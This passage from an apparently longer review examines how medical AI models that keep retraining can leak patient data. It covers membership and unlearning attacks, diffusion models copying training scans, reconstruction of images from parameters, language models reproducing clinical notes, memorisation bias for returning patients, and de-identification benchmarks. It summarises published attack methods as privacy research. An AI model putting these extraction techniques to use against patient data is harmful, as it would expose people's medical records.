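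The group measured accuracy rather than attacking the network, so its results are only indirect evidence of what an attacker could find. The January radiograph's trace may fade over the next few versions if the image leaves the training data after one update, but if it stays in the buffer, comparing December's version with July's may still expose it. The buffer might make it harder to tell when the radiograph was added, since the score can rise a little with each update instead of all at once.

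Kozal and colleagues also found that filling a large buffer with images that the network probably memorised improves accuracy. A developer who did this would keep and repeatedly train on images from unusual patients, who are often the easiest to detect.

### When a patient withdraws

Deleting a patient's data from a trained model, known as machine unlearning, is also an update. The most thorough method, exact retraining, is to train a new model from scratch without the record. Because this takes a lot of computation, some developers divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and average the models' answers. They then have to retrain only the model that used the deleted record. Approximate unlearning, which needs even less computation, adjusts the existing parameters to reduce the record's influence but may not remove it entirely.

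Suppose the woman with the January radiograph withdraws her consent in May. The May version of the model gives her image a score of 1.9, and the June version, which the company retrained without it, gives 1.1. The June version's parameters contain nothing from her image, but the unusual drop suggests to anyone with both scores that the company had trained on her radiograph and then stopped. Few patients ask for deletion, so she may be easy to single out.

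Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this risk in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. They trained models on 5,000 records each, deleted one record, retrained from scratch, and tested whether an attacker could detect the deleted record. The table compares the AUC of an ordinary membership attack on the original model with that of an attack that uses both versions.

| Data | Model | Original only | Both versions |
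|---|---|---|---|
| New York check-ins | Logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Personal income records | Decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Small photographs | DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small photographs | ResNet50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Handwritten digits | Small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

For the first two models, an attacker could learn almost nothing about the record from the original model until the developer deleted the record. The digits model leaked very little in either test, so deletion does not always expose people. The attack is easiest when the two versions differ by exactly one record, but Chen and colleagues report that it still worked when the developer deleted several records together, or added new ones at the same time.

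A deletion can also affect the privacy of patients whose records the developer keeps. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) shows that someone who requests a deletion, and has access to the model before and after it, can use the two versions to detect other people's retained records.

The developer could show only the predicted label, or use temperature scaling, which makes the confidence scores less extreme. Both defences worked against Chen and colleagues' attack, as did differential privacy, but showing only the highest confidence score did not. However, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a later attack that detects deleted records from predicted labels alone.

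Research on medical images has concentrated on whether unlearning works. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) tested an approximate unlearning method on photographs of the eye and MRI scans. It measured accuracy on the deleted and remaining images, and used a membership attack for which the ideal result was 0.5. *GRIN+* (2026) points out that many approximate methods assume a similar number of examples of each condition, which medical collections rarely have. It describes a conflict among privacy, speed and accuracy when the data are unbalanced.

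A membership test on the new version can show whether a trace of the deleted image remains there, but not whether the old version would expose the patient. The new version should pass such a test after exact retraining, yet Chen and colleagues used exact retraining and their comparison of the two versions still reached an AUC of 0.983.

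## Recovering images and notes from a trained model

Most of the attacks described so far require a copy of the patient's record. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has no copy and tries to recover training images or text from the model. Image generators can produce near-copies of the scans they trained on. Researchers who tried to rebuild medical images from a classifier's parameters got nothing recognisable. A language model can reproduce long passages of a patient's notes for someone who knows little more about the patient than an appointment reminder would show. These results all come from laboratory tests, not from systems in use.

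### Generators that copy their training scans

Some researchers train image generators on private scans so they can share artificial scans instead of real ones. A common type, the diffusion model, learns to remove random noise added to the training scans. It can then produce a new scan from pure noise. RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora’s Box of Privacy-Related Risks* (2026) raises the question of how similar an artificial scan can be to a real one without compromising the patient's privacy.

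There is no agreed answer, so anyone looking for copies has to choose a threshold. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, chose theirs by measuring how similar scans of different people normally are:

1. They generated as many artificial scans as there were training scans.
2. They trained a separate network to give a scan and its flipped or rotated versions similar embeddings, and different scans dissimilar ones. Comparing pixels would miss a copy that the generator had slightly rotated.
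3. For each training scan, they found the most similar real scan that the generator had not trained on. They set the threshold at the similarity that only 5% of these pairs exceeded.
4. They then found the artificial scan most similar to each training scan, and counted it as a copy if the similarity was above the threshold.

The group trained seven diffusion models on four kinds of scan. On average, the models copied 37.2% of their training scans, and 68.7% of the artificial scans they produced were copies. The 2025 version in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* gives the same figures. The table shows the results for the software whose scans radiologists generally rated best. The last column is for models trained with augmentation, in which the program randomly flips and slightly rotates the training scans.

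| Type of scan | Training scans | Training scans copied | Artificial scans that were copies | Training scans copied, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT of heart arteries (small regions) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 36.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 27.1% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
| Radiograph | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% |

Some of these detections are false alarms, since the detector also flagged 5.9% of radiographs that the generator had never trained on. The 32.6% without augmentation is far above that rate, but the 5.6% with augmentation is slightly below it, so augmentation may have prevented nearly all the copying of radiographs. Two experts also graded 50 of the flagged radiographs from the model without augmentation. Each rejected six and judged most of the others to be copies with small differences, such as missing fine vessels. Matching software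 might still recognise the patient despite such differences, because it relies heavily on the ribs and the outline of the chest.

A larger training set makes each patient's images less likely to be copied but may not reduce the number of patients copied. When the group increased the set from 5,000 to 20,000 radiographs and trained on each one 3,000 times, the share copied fell from about 54% to 18%, but the number copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Copying fell further, to 5.7% of the 20,000, when the group held the total amount of training fixed and so trained on each image fewer times.

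Someone who generates a realistic scan can't tell from the picture alone whether it is a copy of a training scan. They would have to compare it with known scans or use a membership test, as *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* points out. Repetition might be a clue, because copied radiographs appeared about 1.7 times on average among the generated images.

*Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a scan was used to train a medical image generator. The attacker adds noise to the scan, has the model remove it, and measures how closely the result matches the original. Models tend to restore their training scans more accurately than other scans. But very fine detail is hard for any model to restore, and an empty black background is easy, whether or not the model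 trained on the scan. The attack therefore ignores the most and least detailed 15% of small patches and compares the rest.

On chest radiographs, the attack had an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.907 for the best earlier method tested. It detected 40.9% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. On brain MRI, the AUC was 0.926 and the detection rate 32.8%. The MRI result is less convincing because all the non-training scans came from one institution that had supplied none of the training scans, so the attack may partly have detected where scans came from rather than whether they were used in training. The attacker needs to run the model's noise-removal steps on a chosen image, which is easy with a downloaded model but not through a website that only returns finished images.

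The radiograph generator was trained on only about 3,600 images, and the training settings imply that it processed each one roughly 5,300 times. A company that trained an image generator on chatbot uploads would probably have far more images and use each one far less. Its generator would then be much less likely to copy a radiograph that one woman uploaded once, although repeated uploads or a replay buffer would raise the risk. A chatbot that answers only in text can't return a scan this way.

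### Rebuilding images from a classifier's parameters

A classifier outputs scores instead of pictures, so an attacker who wants its training images has to reconstruct them from the model's parameters. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, reconstructed photographs of food, animals and plants this way. They assumed the developer had trained only a small head on the embeddings from a public encoder.

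The first stage recovers embeddings. For certain kinds of network that train for long enough to sort every training image correctly, theory predicts that the parameters approach a particular sum:

w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇φ(xᵢ)

Here w is the list of the head's parameters, xᵢ is the embedding of training image i, and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The term ∇φ(xᵢ) lists how much the head's output for that embedding would change if each parameter changed slightly. The weight λᵢ is zero for images that the head classifies easily and positive for those nearest the boundary between the two labels, so the parameters depend most on the images that are hardest to classify.

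The attacker knows w but not the embeddings. A program starts with random values for the embeddings and adjusts them until the sum on the right is as close as possible to w. Oz and colleagues repeated this 50 to 100 times per model, which produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings.

The second stage, inversion, turns an embedding into a picture. The program searches for an image that the public encoder would convert into nearly the same embedding. This took about 30 minutes per embedding, so inverting 25,000 would have taken one processor more than a year. The group found that good candidates tend to resemble one another, so it sorted the candidates into clusters and inverted one from each of the 45 largest. Many of the pictures clearly resembled training photographs. However, each head had trained on only 100 images and processed them 10,000 times.

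*Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested whether the attack works on medical images. The study covered 16 foundation models, 12 of them medical, and seven datasets of X-rays, pathology images and eye images. On average, the first stage worked better on X-rays than on the other two types. But the second stage did not produce a recognisable image of any type, and the researchers rate the current risk as low.

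The likely reason is that an embedding leaves out most of an image's detail, so many different pictures can have almost the same embedding. The search has to guess the missing detail, and a plausible guess at a photograph of a pizza still looks like the pizza. Radiographs of different people are very similar, so a guess has to get small anatomical details right before anyone would recognise the original. Oz and colleagues found that even with everyday photographs, some encoders were much harder to invert than others.

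The ICML study also found that the complete attack consistently failed if the developer trained only a linear layer on top of the encoder. The formula helps explain why. In a linear head with one output, ∇φ(xᵢ) is the embedding xᵢ, so the parameters are a weighted sum of embeddings, and many different sets of embeddings can produce the same sum.

The heads that Oz and colleagues attacked had a hidden layer of 500 units, and each embedding had 768 numbers. The attacker therefore had about 384,000 parameters from which to work out the embeddings of 100 images, a total of 76,800 numbers. A linear head with one output would have had only 768 parameters.

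The ICML study calls this defence future-proof, which seems fair for an attack on one version of a model trained on many patients, but less clearly so for continual learning. If a company updated a linear head with a single image, using the ordinary training method, the head's parameters would change by a multiple of that image's embedding. Anyone with both versions could calculate this change by subtracting one from the other. Askari and Golnari found that a linear head makes membership tests less accurate but does not prevent them.

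An attacker may not need a picture. The brain MRI experiments showed that embeddings alone can match two scans of the same person. If the first stage recovered the embedding of the January radiograph accurately enough, someone with a named scan of the same woman might be able to link the two. The ICML study rated the risk of recovering recognisable images, not the risk of linking scans through their embeddings.

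Inversion may also improve. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model*, recovered electrocardiograms from the embeddings that a cloud service would return to its customers. However, an electrocardiogram is a much simpler signal than a radiograph, and the attacker had the exact embedding instead of an estimate from the parameters. *MEDUSA* (2025) reports high-quality reconstructions of medical images from a model's outputs, using substitute models trained on public data. Part of its evidence is that the reconstructions work well as training data, but a typical-looking scan could do that without resembling any particular patient's scan.

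Medical models can retain information about single images even when attempts to recover those images fail. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues compared a model's error on an image with the error of an otherwise identical model trained without that image. They found memorisation in every combination of model and dataset they tested. The rarest class of image was not the most memorised, so a developer who protected only patients with the rarest conditions could miss others who were more exposed.

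The attack on parameters is a remote risk for a consumer chatbot. Ordinary users never see the parameters, and an employee or thief who had them would have to attack a much larger model than the small heads in these experiments. The linear-layer defence would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because training one to write better answers usually requires changing much more than one final layer.

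### A language model that completes a patient's notes

Recovering text can be much simpler, because the attacker only has to give the model the beginning of a note and let it continue. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested how much an attacker would need to know. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in the US. The notes still contained names and other identifying details. Every patient's record included at least one of six sensitive items: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV.

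The researchers prompted the model with increasing amounts of information about a patient and had it generate a note. Another AI model judged whether the note disclosed a sensitive item. If the prompt could have revealed the item, the researchers removed the clue or excluded the patient. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing patients with the item from those without it.

| Information in the prompt | Average of six items | Abortion | HIV |
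|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medication | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Appointment details: name, birth date, last visit, clinician, practice location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Appointment details, plus reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Appointment details, plus reason and history of the illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

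The biggest increase came from adding the appointment details, which a relative, a billing clerk or anyone who saw a confirmation email might know. To check whether the model was guessing from age and sex, the group gave it the same kind of prompt about similar patients whose notes it had not trained on. For them, the AUC was about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV. Most of the model's success therefore came from training on the patient's own notes.

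When the model was given the appointment details, 95.9% of the notes it generated contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens (words or parts of words) copied exactly from the patient's records. These notes drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's real notes, so details of one visit could lead the model to reproduce text from others.

Much of the copied text was harmless. Template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms that the patient did not have, made up 36% of the copied tokens. Almost half of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients, so counting every exact match as a privacy breach would exaggerate the harm. But of the passages that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Clinicians often paste old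 text into new notes, which probably makes that text easier for a model to memorise.

The AUCs also make the attack look more reliable than it would be in practice. They are based only on generated notes that mentioned the item. For abortion and HIV, that was about a third of the notes, averaged across the prompts. When the model disclosed HIV in response to the appointment details, the disclosure was correct every time, but nearly half of the test patients had HIV. The test included about 109 patients without it, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 2% or 3%. In the training data, where about 1% of patients had HIV, false disclosures at that rate could outnumber true ones.

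An earlier study, *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025), found almost no leakage from Llemr, a model that answers questions about health records. The membership attack had an AUC of 0.539, and rewording the questions and answers barely changed the result (0.540). An attacker would therefore not need the exact text, but would learn little even with it.

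The two studies are compatible. Nemecek and colleagues tried to detect whether a question and its answer were in the training data, while Ronaghi and colleagues had their model write whole notes. Llemr's developers had also used records without names, so an attacker could not prompt the model with a patient's name and appointment to get the rest of the record. Removing those details before training might prevent much of the leakage that Ronaghi and colleagues found, but they did not test this.

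### Harmful and harmless recall

A medical model should be able to infer a diagnosis that a patient has not mentioned. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. A model that suggests tuberculosis is using medical knowledge. But if the model is given only high blood pressure and knee pain, and suggests tuberculosis because a 36-year-old in its training data had it, it is disclosing that person's record.

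A group led from MIT designed six tests to distinguish memorised patient records from general patterns a model has learned. Four measure how much a model reveals through the records it generates, its embeddings and membership attacks. The fifth changes identifying details in the prompt, such as age, to see whether a sensitive prediction disappears. The model may have memorised one patient's record if it does, but is probably using a general pattern if the prediction remains for people of similar ages. The sixth looks at small groups, such as patients with a diagnosis that appears only once in the training data.

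They applied the tests to EHRMamba2, which generates sequences of medical codes rather than text, and found mostly weak leakage. They flagged a patient if a sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the records the model generated from that patient's details. Given only demographic details, the model never reached this threshold. When it was given the first 50 codes of a record, they flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition. About 72% of these flags were correct, but the correct flags covered only 11% of the patients who had such a condition. The membership test found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others.

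Some predictions are hard to classify as either memorisation or medical inference. When a record showed a very low count of certain immune cells, the model predicted HIV, a reasonable medical inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little except a history of falls. The researchers flagged this as possible memorisation, though falls are a plausible sign of heavy drinking. The age test can't fully settle such cases, because the true risk of many conditions changes with age. Comparing patients in the training data with similar patients outside it, as Ronaghi and colleagues did, provides stronger evidence but requires access to both groups' records.

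Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on both studies, says in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* (2026) that "there is very little risk of harm" if an attacker must already know a dozen laboratory results. This reasoning suits EHRMamba2, which revealed more only when the prompt contained much of the patient's record. It is less reassuring for the model trained on notes, because appointment details are much easier to get than laboratory results.

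### Scans and questions in one conversation

Suppose the woman uploads her January radiograph to a chatbot and types her name, her surgeon's name, the date of her operation and a question about her cough. If the company trains on the conversation, the text is probably a greater risk than the image. Rebuilding the image would require the model's parameters and a better inversion method, while anyone with an account could try to prompt the chatbot for the text.

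One conversation would still be much less exposed than the records in Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment. Their patients averaged 14 notes each, often with repeated passages, and the model trained on all of them three times. Someone who asks about the same illness every week and pastes in the same report each time would be closer to those conditions. The researchers also tested the model before the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training might stop the model from continuing notes word for word, but could also make it more likely to answer a direct question about a patient. There is no known public test of a chatbot trained on uploaded scans together with the accompanying questions.

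A model could leak patients' details without being attacked. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* describes a hypothetical hospital model that helps doctors write discharge notes. A doctor accepts a suggested line about a cardiology appointment, which puts another patient's name and appointment into the chart. A company can filter such details out of a chatbot's answers, but they remain in the model's parameters, and users may get around the filter by rewording their requests. The same paper cites evidence that models memorise examples from late in training more than earlier ones. In continual learning, that would make the newest conversations the most exposed.

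If text leaked without a name, an attacker might still be able to connect it to a scan, as in the earlier tests that matched radiographs to reports. When the attacker knew only sex, age band and X-ray view, 68% of the 100 most confident matches were correct. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share fell to 37% when the rest of the dataset's reports were added, for a total of 123,100 studies. The attacker in these tests already had the reports, and a chatbot user's question would usually contain less clinical detail than a radiologist's report. But people often mention their age and sex when they ask about a scan, two of the three details the attack used to narrow the search.

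## When the model has already learned from the patient it is examining

Memorisation can harm a patient even if nobody attacks the model. For example, a woman who comes back in June could get too low a pneumonia score because the model trained on her healthy radiograph from January.

Training a model on a patient's earlier records shifts its later predictions for that patient towards their earlier state of health, an effect Knolle and colleagues call memorisation bias. Their follow-up study from September 2026 found it in laboratory models trained on real patients' data. Nobody has published a measurement of it from a system in use.

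### A known problem in testing

A model can look more accurate than it is if the same patients appear in its training and test data. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers divided brain MRI slices at random between training and test sets. This inflated the accuracy of detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets, because slices of one person's brain are nearly identical.

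Whole scans of the same person from different visits cause a similar problem. *How You Split Matters* (2023) trained a network to sort people into cognitively normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups. Dividing the data scan by scan gave the best cross-validation results but the largest drop in accuracy afterwards. Reserving each person's later visits for testing didn't solve the problem, because the network had still trained on the same people. It may have partly learned to recognise individuals instead of the disease.

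The usual remedy is to put all of a patient's scans in either the training data or the test data, as *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) did. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy on patients the model has not learned from. In June, however, the model has already learned from the woman's images. Even if the company tested every monthly version this way, the reported accuracy would not cover her or anyone else whose images it had used for training.

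### Comparing models with and without the patient

Knolle and colleagues used four datasets from two Boston hospitals. The AUC column shows how well the models diagnosed patients they had not trained on.

| Data | Records | Patients | Main type of model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms, Beth Israel Deaconess | 799,981 | 161,332 | Neural network, 14 million parameters | 0.935 |
| Chest radiographs, Beth Israel Deaconess | 357,522 | 61,868 | Neural network, 7 million parameters | 0.797 |
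| Emergency department records, Beth Israel Deaconess | 418,007 | 201,213 | Random forest | 0.834 |
| Electrocardiograms, Massachusetts General | 10,457,413 | 1,802,104 | Neural network, 14 million parameters | 0.954 |

For each dataset, they did the following:

1. They put each patient's records in date order and cut the sequence just before a condition appeared for the first time. The records before the cut were for training, and those after it were the "future" records. In the largest dataset, they tried to leave at least two new conditions after the cut.
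2. They trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 models.
3. They ran each future record through all 200 models and compared the predictions of the 100 that had trained on that patient's earlier records with the predictions of the other 100.
4. As a control, they divided the same 200 models into two random groups and repeated the comparison.

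The comparison in step 3 uses a measure called the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × (average gap between the groups) − (average gap within the first group) − (average gap within the second group)

Suppose each group had only two models. The pair trained on the January radiograph gives the June image pneumonia scores of 0.20 and 0.24, and the other pair gives 0.32 and 0.36. The average gap between the groups is 0.12. Within each group it is 0.02, counting each model's gap of zero with itself. The energy distance is twice the gap between the groups minus the gap within each group, or 0.24 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.20. If training on her image made no difference, the true value would be zero. The real test compares the scores for all diagnoses together, and the researchers set it so that about 5% of the records it flagged would be false alarms.

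The basic method resembles the membership tests that Knolle and colleagues described in *Nature*, but here the models are tested on a record that none of them trained on. The random control flagged no records in the emergency department data, where the group reported it in detail, so chance differences between models are unlikely to explain the results.

### Large shifts, sometimes decades later

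In every dataset, the scores for some future records shifted, and the largest shifts exceeded 70 percentage points. A shift of that size could take a patient's score for a disease from 0.85 to below 0.15. Each shift is the difference between two averages of 100 models, so one odd training run can't explain it. But the largest shifts were the most extreme cases in very large datasets, and each was measured on whichever diagnosis changed most, so they are a poor guide to what a typical patient would experience.

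In the Massachusetts General data, the effect was still detectable on electrocardiograms recorded more than 25 years after the ones used for training. Few patients have records that far apart, so the evidence is limited, and the group thinks it has probably underestimated how long the bias lasts. The bias could plausibly last for many years with chest radiographs too, because Packhäuser and colleagues' network recognised most patients from images taken twelve years apart.

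The chest radiograph models showed the bias even though the researchers had taken ordinary precautions against overfitting. They started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, randomly flipped, shifted and rotated the radiographs during training, and kept the version of each model that did best on new patients. A developer who took the same precautions could still release a biased model.

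Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the effect in images. In *Memorisation Bias*, they tested models on chest radiographs from CheXpert and on cross-sectional scans of the retina. Later predictions differed significantly for only a small proportion of the patients whose data they used for training. On the retinal scans, though, the number of affected patients rose substantially as the models grew from 1.5 million to 80 million parameters. The larger models were also more accurate, so a company that chose a model on accuracy alone might choose the one with the most bias.

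The type of model mattered even more in the emergency department data. The random forest memorised nearly all of its training records, while the neural network and logistic regression memorised very few. Yet all three predicted outcomes for new patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.834, 0.834 and 0.825. A hospital using a random forest for this task could switch to a neural network with practically no loss in predictive performance. How far that would protect returning patients is less certain, because a change in the model's behaviour on a training record doesn't always carry over to the patient's next visit.

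### Missed new conditions and easier old ones

A shift in the score affects a diagnosis only if it moves the score across the cut-off for raising an alert. Suppose the cut-off for pneumonia is 0.30. A model that had never trained on the woman's images gives her June radiograph 0.34 and alerts the radiologist. The model that trained on her January image gives it 0.22 and raises no alert. If her pneumonia were obvious enough for the first model to give it 0.90, the same drop of 0.12 would still leave the score well above the cut-off.

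To estimate how often this might matter, Knolle and colleagues chose a cut-off for each condition that gave the highest combined sensitivity and specificity on patients outside the training data. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model detects, and specificity is the share of people without it that the model correctly clears. They then looked separately at conditions that were new for a patient and conditions that had not changed.

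When the model had trained on the patient's earlier records, its sensitivity was significantly lower for new conditions, while both its sensitivity and specificity were higher for unchanged ones. If the woman had had an enlarged heart in January, training on that image would have made the model more likely to spot it in June. But her doctors would already have known about her heart, and in June they need the software's help with the pneumonia.

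The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and it can't be turned into a rate for ordinary hospitals because the researchers cut each patient's records just before a new condition, deliberately collecting more new conditions than a hospital would normally see. They also measured the loss of sensitivity only on future records where they had already detected a shift, so that loss doesn't apply to every returning patient. No radiologist saw the predictions, and one might well have noticed the pneumonia without an alert.

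"New condition" is also a broad term here. The 14 chest radiograph labels include "support devices" and "no finding", so a new condition could be a newly inserted tube. Many of the electrocardiogram labels came from automated readings, not from a doctor's diagnosis. The study provides good evidence of the direction of the error, but much weaker evidence of how many people it would harm.

It was not designed to measure the opposite error, a false alarm for a disease that has cleared up. If the model does pull predictions towards a patient's earlier state of health, someone who had pneumonia in January and recovered might get too high a pneumonia score in June.

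A clinical trial could miss the problem altogether, because patients often return with the same conditions. The invented figures below are for 1,000 returning patients who are ill.

| Patients | Number | Detected by a model that never trained on them | Detected by a model that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same condition as before | 900 | 720 | 756 |
| New condition | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 826 |

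Overall sensitivity rises from 80% to 82.6%, although the model misses ten more patients with a new condition. Knolle and colleagues warn that a trial would probably reach the wrong conclusion about these patients unless it analysed new conditions separately. The same would be true of a company's routine checks on each monthly version.

### What monthly retraining might change

Knolle and colleagues trained each model once. In the running example, the June model has had several more updates since it first trained on the January radiograph. No experiment has tested how these later updates affect memorisation bias. The closest evidence comes from non-medical models.

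If the company used the image only in January, later updates might make the model forget it. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) added a few unusual examples to an image classifier's training data, repeated them ten times, and then never used them again. A membership attack stayed very precise for many epochs, and its precision fell to about 65% only after ten. Other models also forgot, but the researchers showed that in the worst case a model can retain a trace of an example forever.

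Ten epochs in that experiment took about 50,000 training steps. A monthly update on 5,000 radiographs, in batches of 256, would take about 20 steps per epoch. Forgetting also depends on factors other than the number of steps, but five months of such small updates may not erase the January image from the model.

A replay buffer would probably slow the forgetting further. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a language model on six sets of facts in sequence. After five further updates, the model retained 84.8% of its original recall of the first set when half of each update's training material came from earlier sets, but 19.3% when none did. Kozal and colleagues found that the images a network memorises most strongly are also the ones it forgets fastest after they leave the training data. Patients with unusual anatomy might therefore benefit most if a company dropped their images from the buffer.

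Kozal and colleagues also found more memorisation when a network had to distinguish more kinds of object. That could matter when a developer retrains a medical model to recognise additional conditions, as the Mayo Clinic group did with implants.

Retraining could also reverse the bias. Suppose the company adds the June radiograph to its next update set, labelled "pneumonia". By August the woman has recovered, but the model examining her has recently trained on an image of her chest when she was ill. It is not known whether the healthy January image or the more recent June one would then influence the model more.

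### Why anonymity gets in the way

Removing the woman's name from the January radiograph does not prevent memorisation bias, because the model responds to her chest. Removing the name also makes the bias harder to manage. The hospital could avoid using the model on patients whose data trained it, or at least warn the radiologist, but only if somebody knows who those patients are. When a developer trains on anonymised records, neither the developer nor the hospital nor the patients can easily tell whose data was used.

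The people who prepare the training data could send hospitals a list of everyone in it, but the list would reveal exactly what a membership attack is meant to uncover. The hospital could instead use software to check whether the anatomy in each new radiograph matches any of the training images, but that is re-identification, which contracts like I-MED's forbid.

A company could also use membership tests to find the patients its model has memorised. Training the 200 models for the Massachusetts General data took 1,069 hours of processor time, or about a week on six or seven graphics processors. A company could manage that for a small model it trained once, but it would be harder for a large model with a new version every month. Any patient the test missed would remain unprotected.

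Coded data partly solve this problem. A hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key can check whether it supplied a returning patient's earlier scans, without telling the developer who she is. This would suit a design like Ohio State's, in which one hospital both trains and uses the model, but it would not help if the woman went to a different hospital in June. The hospital would also have to accept that the scans it holds are still personal data, at least under European law.

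Once the hospital knew that the model had trained on her, it could run her June radiograph through the December version, which had not trained on her. The hospital would have to keep old versions available, which makes it easier for an attacker to compare them. This would also work only for patients recently added to the training data. For someone who has had scans at the same hospital for years, there may be no usable version that has never trained on her.

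Withholding the model from patients whose data it was trained on becomes less practical as the training data grow. People with chronic illnesses would lose access first because they have the most scans, and if a company eventually trained on nearly everyone, hospitals could use the software on almost no one. Knolle and colleagues therefore looked for a protection that would let hospitals keep using the model on everyone. Differential privacy almost eliminated the bias on future records when they applied it to whole patients instead of single records.

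## Removing identity before training

A hospital can try to remove a patient's identity from an image before a developer trains on it. The simplest software edits text in the file, and the most drastic replaces the image with an artificial one. Methods that hide more of the patient also change more of the image the model learns from. Researchers tested these methods on research datasets or artificial data, not in a product that keeps learning from its patients.

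| What goes in | What the software changes | What survives | Attack it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| File header | Names, numbers, dates, free text | Every pixel | Reading the name or looking up a record number |
| Image with burned-in text | Pixels under the text | Anatomy elsewhere | Reading the name in the picture |
| Head scan | The face | The brain, and sometimes the jaw and mouth | Face recognition |
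| Chest radiograph | Shape or appearance of the anatomy | Ideally, every sign of disease | Matching two images of one patient |
| Collection of real images | Everything, by generating new images | The general look of the collection | Matching, unless the new image is a copy |

### Cleaning the header

The DICOM standard includes a profile that lists which header fields to delete or replace. It leaves technical settings alone because they can affect how well a model works. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* explains that a model trained on images taken at one X-ray voltage may do worse on images taken at another. For the woman with the January radiograph, the software might replace her name with a code and move all her dates 47 days later. Her radiographs of 14 January and 9 June would then be dated 2 March and 26 July, still 146 days apart.

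The best evidence on how well this works comes from MIDI-B, a 2024 competition. The US National Cancer Institute and its partners took real scans without names and inserted invented names, numbers and dates. Ten teams then cleaned 29,660 test images from 322 patients, and a script checked 581,265 required actions. The teams scored between 97.91% and 99.93% (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge*).

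These scores overstate how well the programs performed, because about 85% of the actions consisted of keeping harmless information or leaving the file in a valid form. A program that returned every file untouched would have scored more than 80%. The hardest privacy task was removing identifying words from free text. In 5,816 such removals, the best team made 103 errors (1.8%) and the worst made 1,338 (23%). The overall winner made 142, or about one for every three series of images. In one case, software deleted "for MASS", the medically useful part, from the description of a breast scan but left in an invented number in the format of a US social security number.

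The winner also missed 11 of the 15 pieces of burned-in text, which barely affected its total score. When Pei and colleagues gave all ten types of action equal weight, its score fell from 99.93% to 92.39% and it dropped from first place to eighth. The German Cancer Research Center's team came first under equal weighting, with 99.79%. Fifteen items are too few to rank teams on burned-in text, but the change shows how much the overall score depends on the weight given to each type of action.

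Some of the errors were disputable. Michie and Doran (2025), in *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem*, improved their entry to 99.61% after the competition and estimated that 0.19% of the actions were genuine failures. They still wanted better recognition of addresses and burned-in text. Most teams used fixed patterns to find identifying text and had to adjust them to the competition's data, which was all in English. A hospital with other scanners, habits or languages would therefore probably have to adjust them again.

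Continual learning also requires the software to give the woman the same code and date shift in June as in January. Otherwise, the developer can't tell that the two scans belong to one patient and may put one in the training data and the other in the test data. So somebody has to keep a key. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* describes a hospital collection in which a local server replaced patient numbers as scans left the hospital's systems, and kept an encrypted link to the original numbers so that doctors could trace a patient if researchers found something medically important. That is a good reason to keep a key, but it means the scans are only pseudonymised.

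### Finding text in the picture

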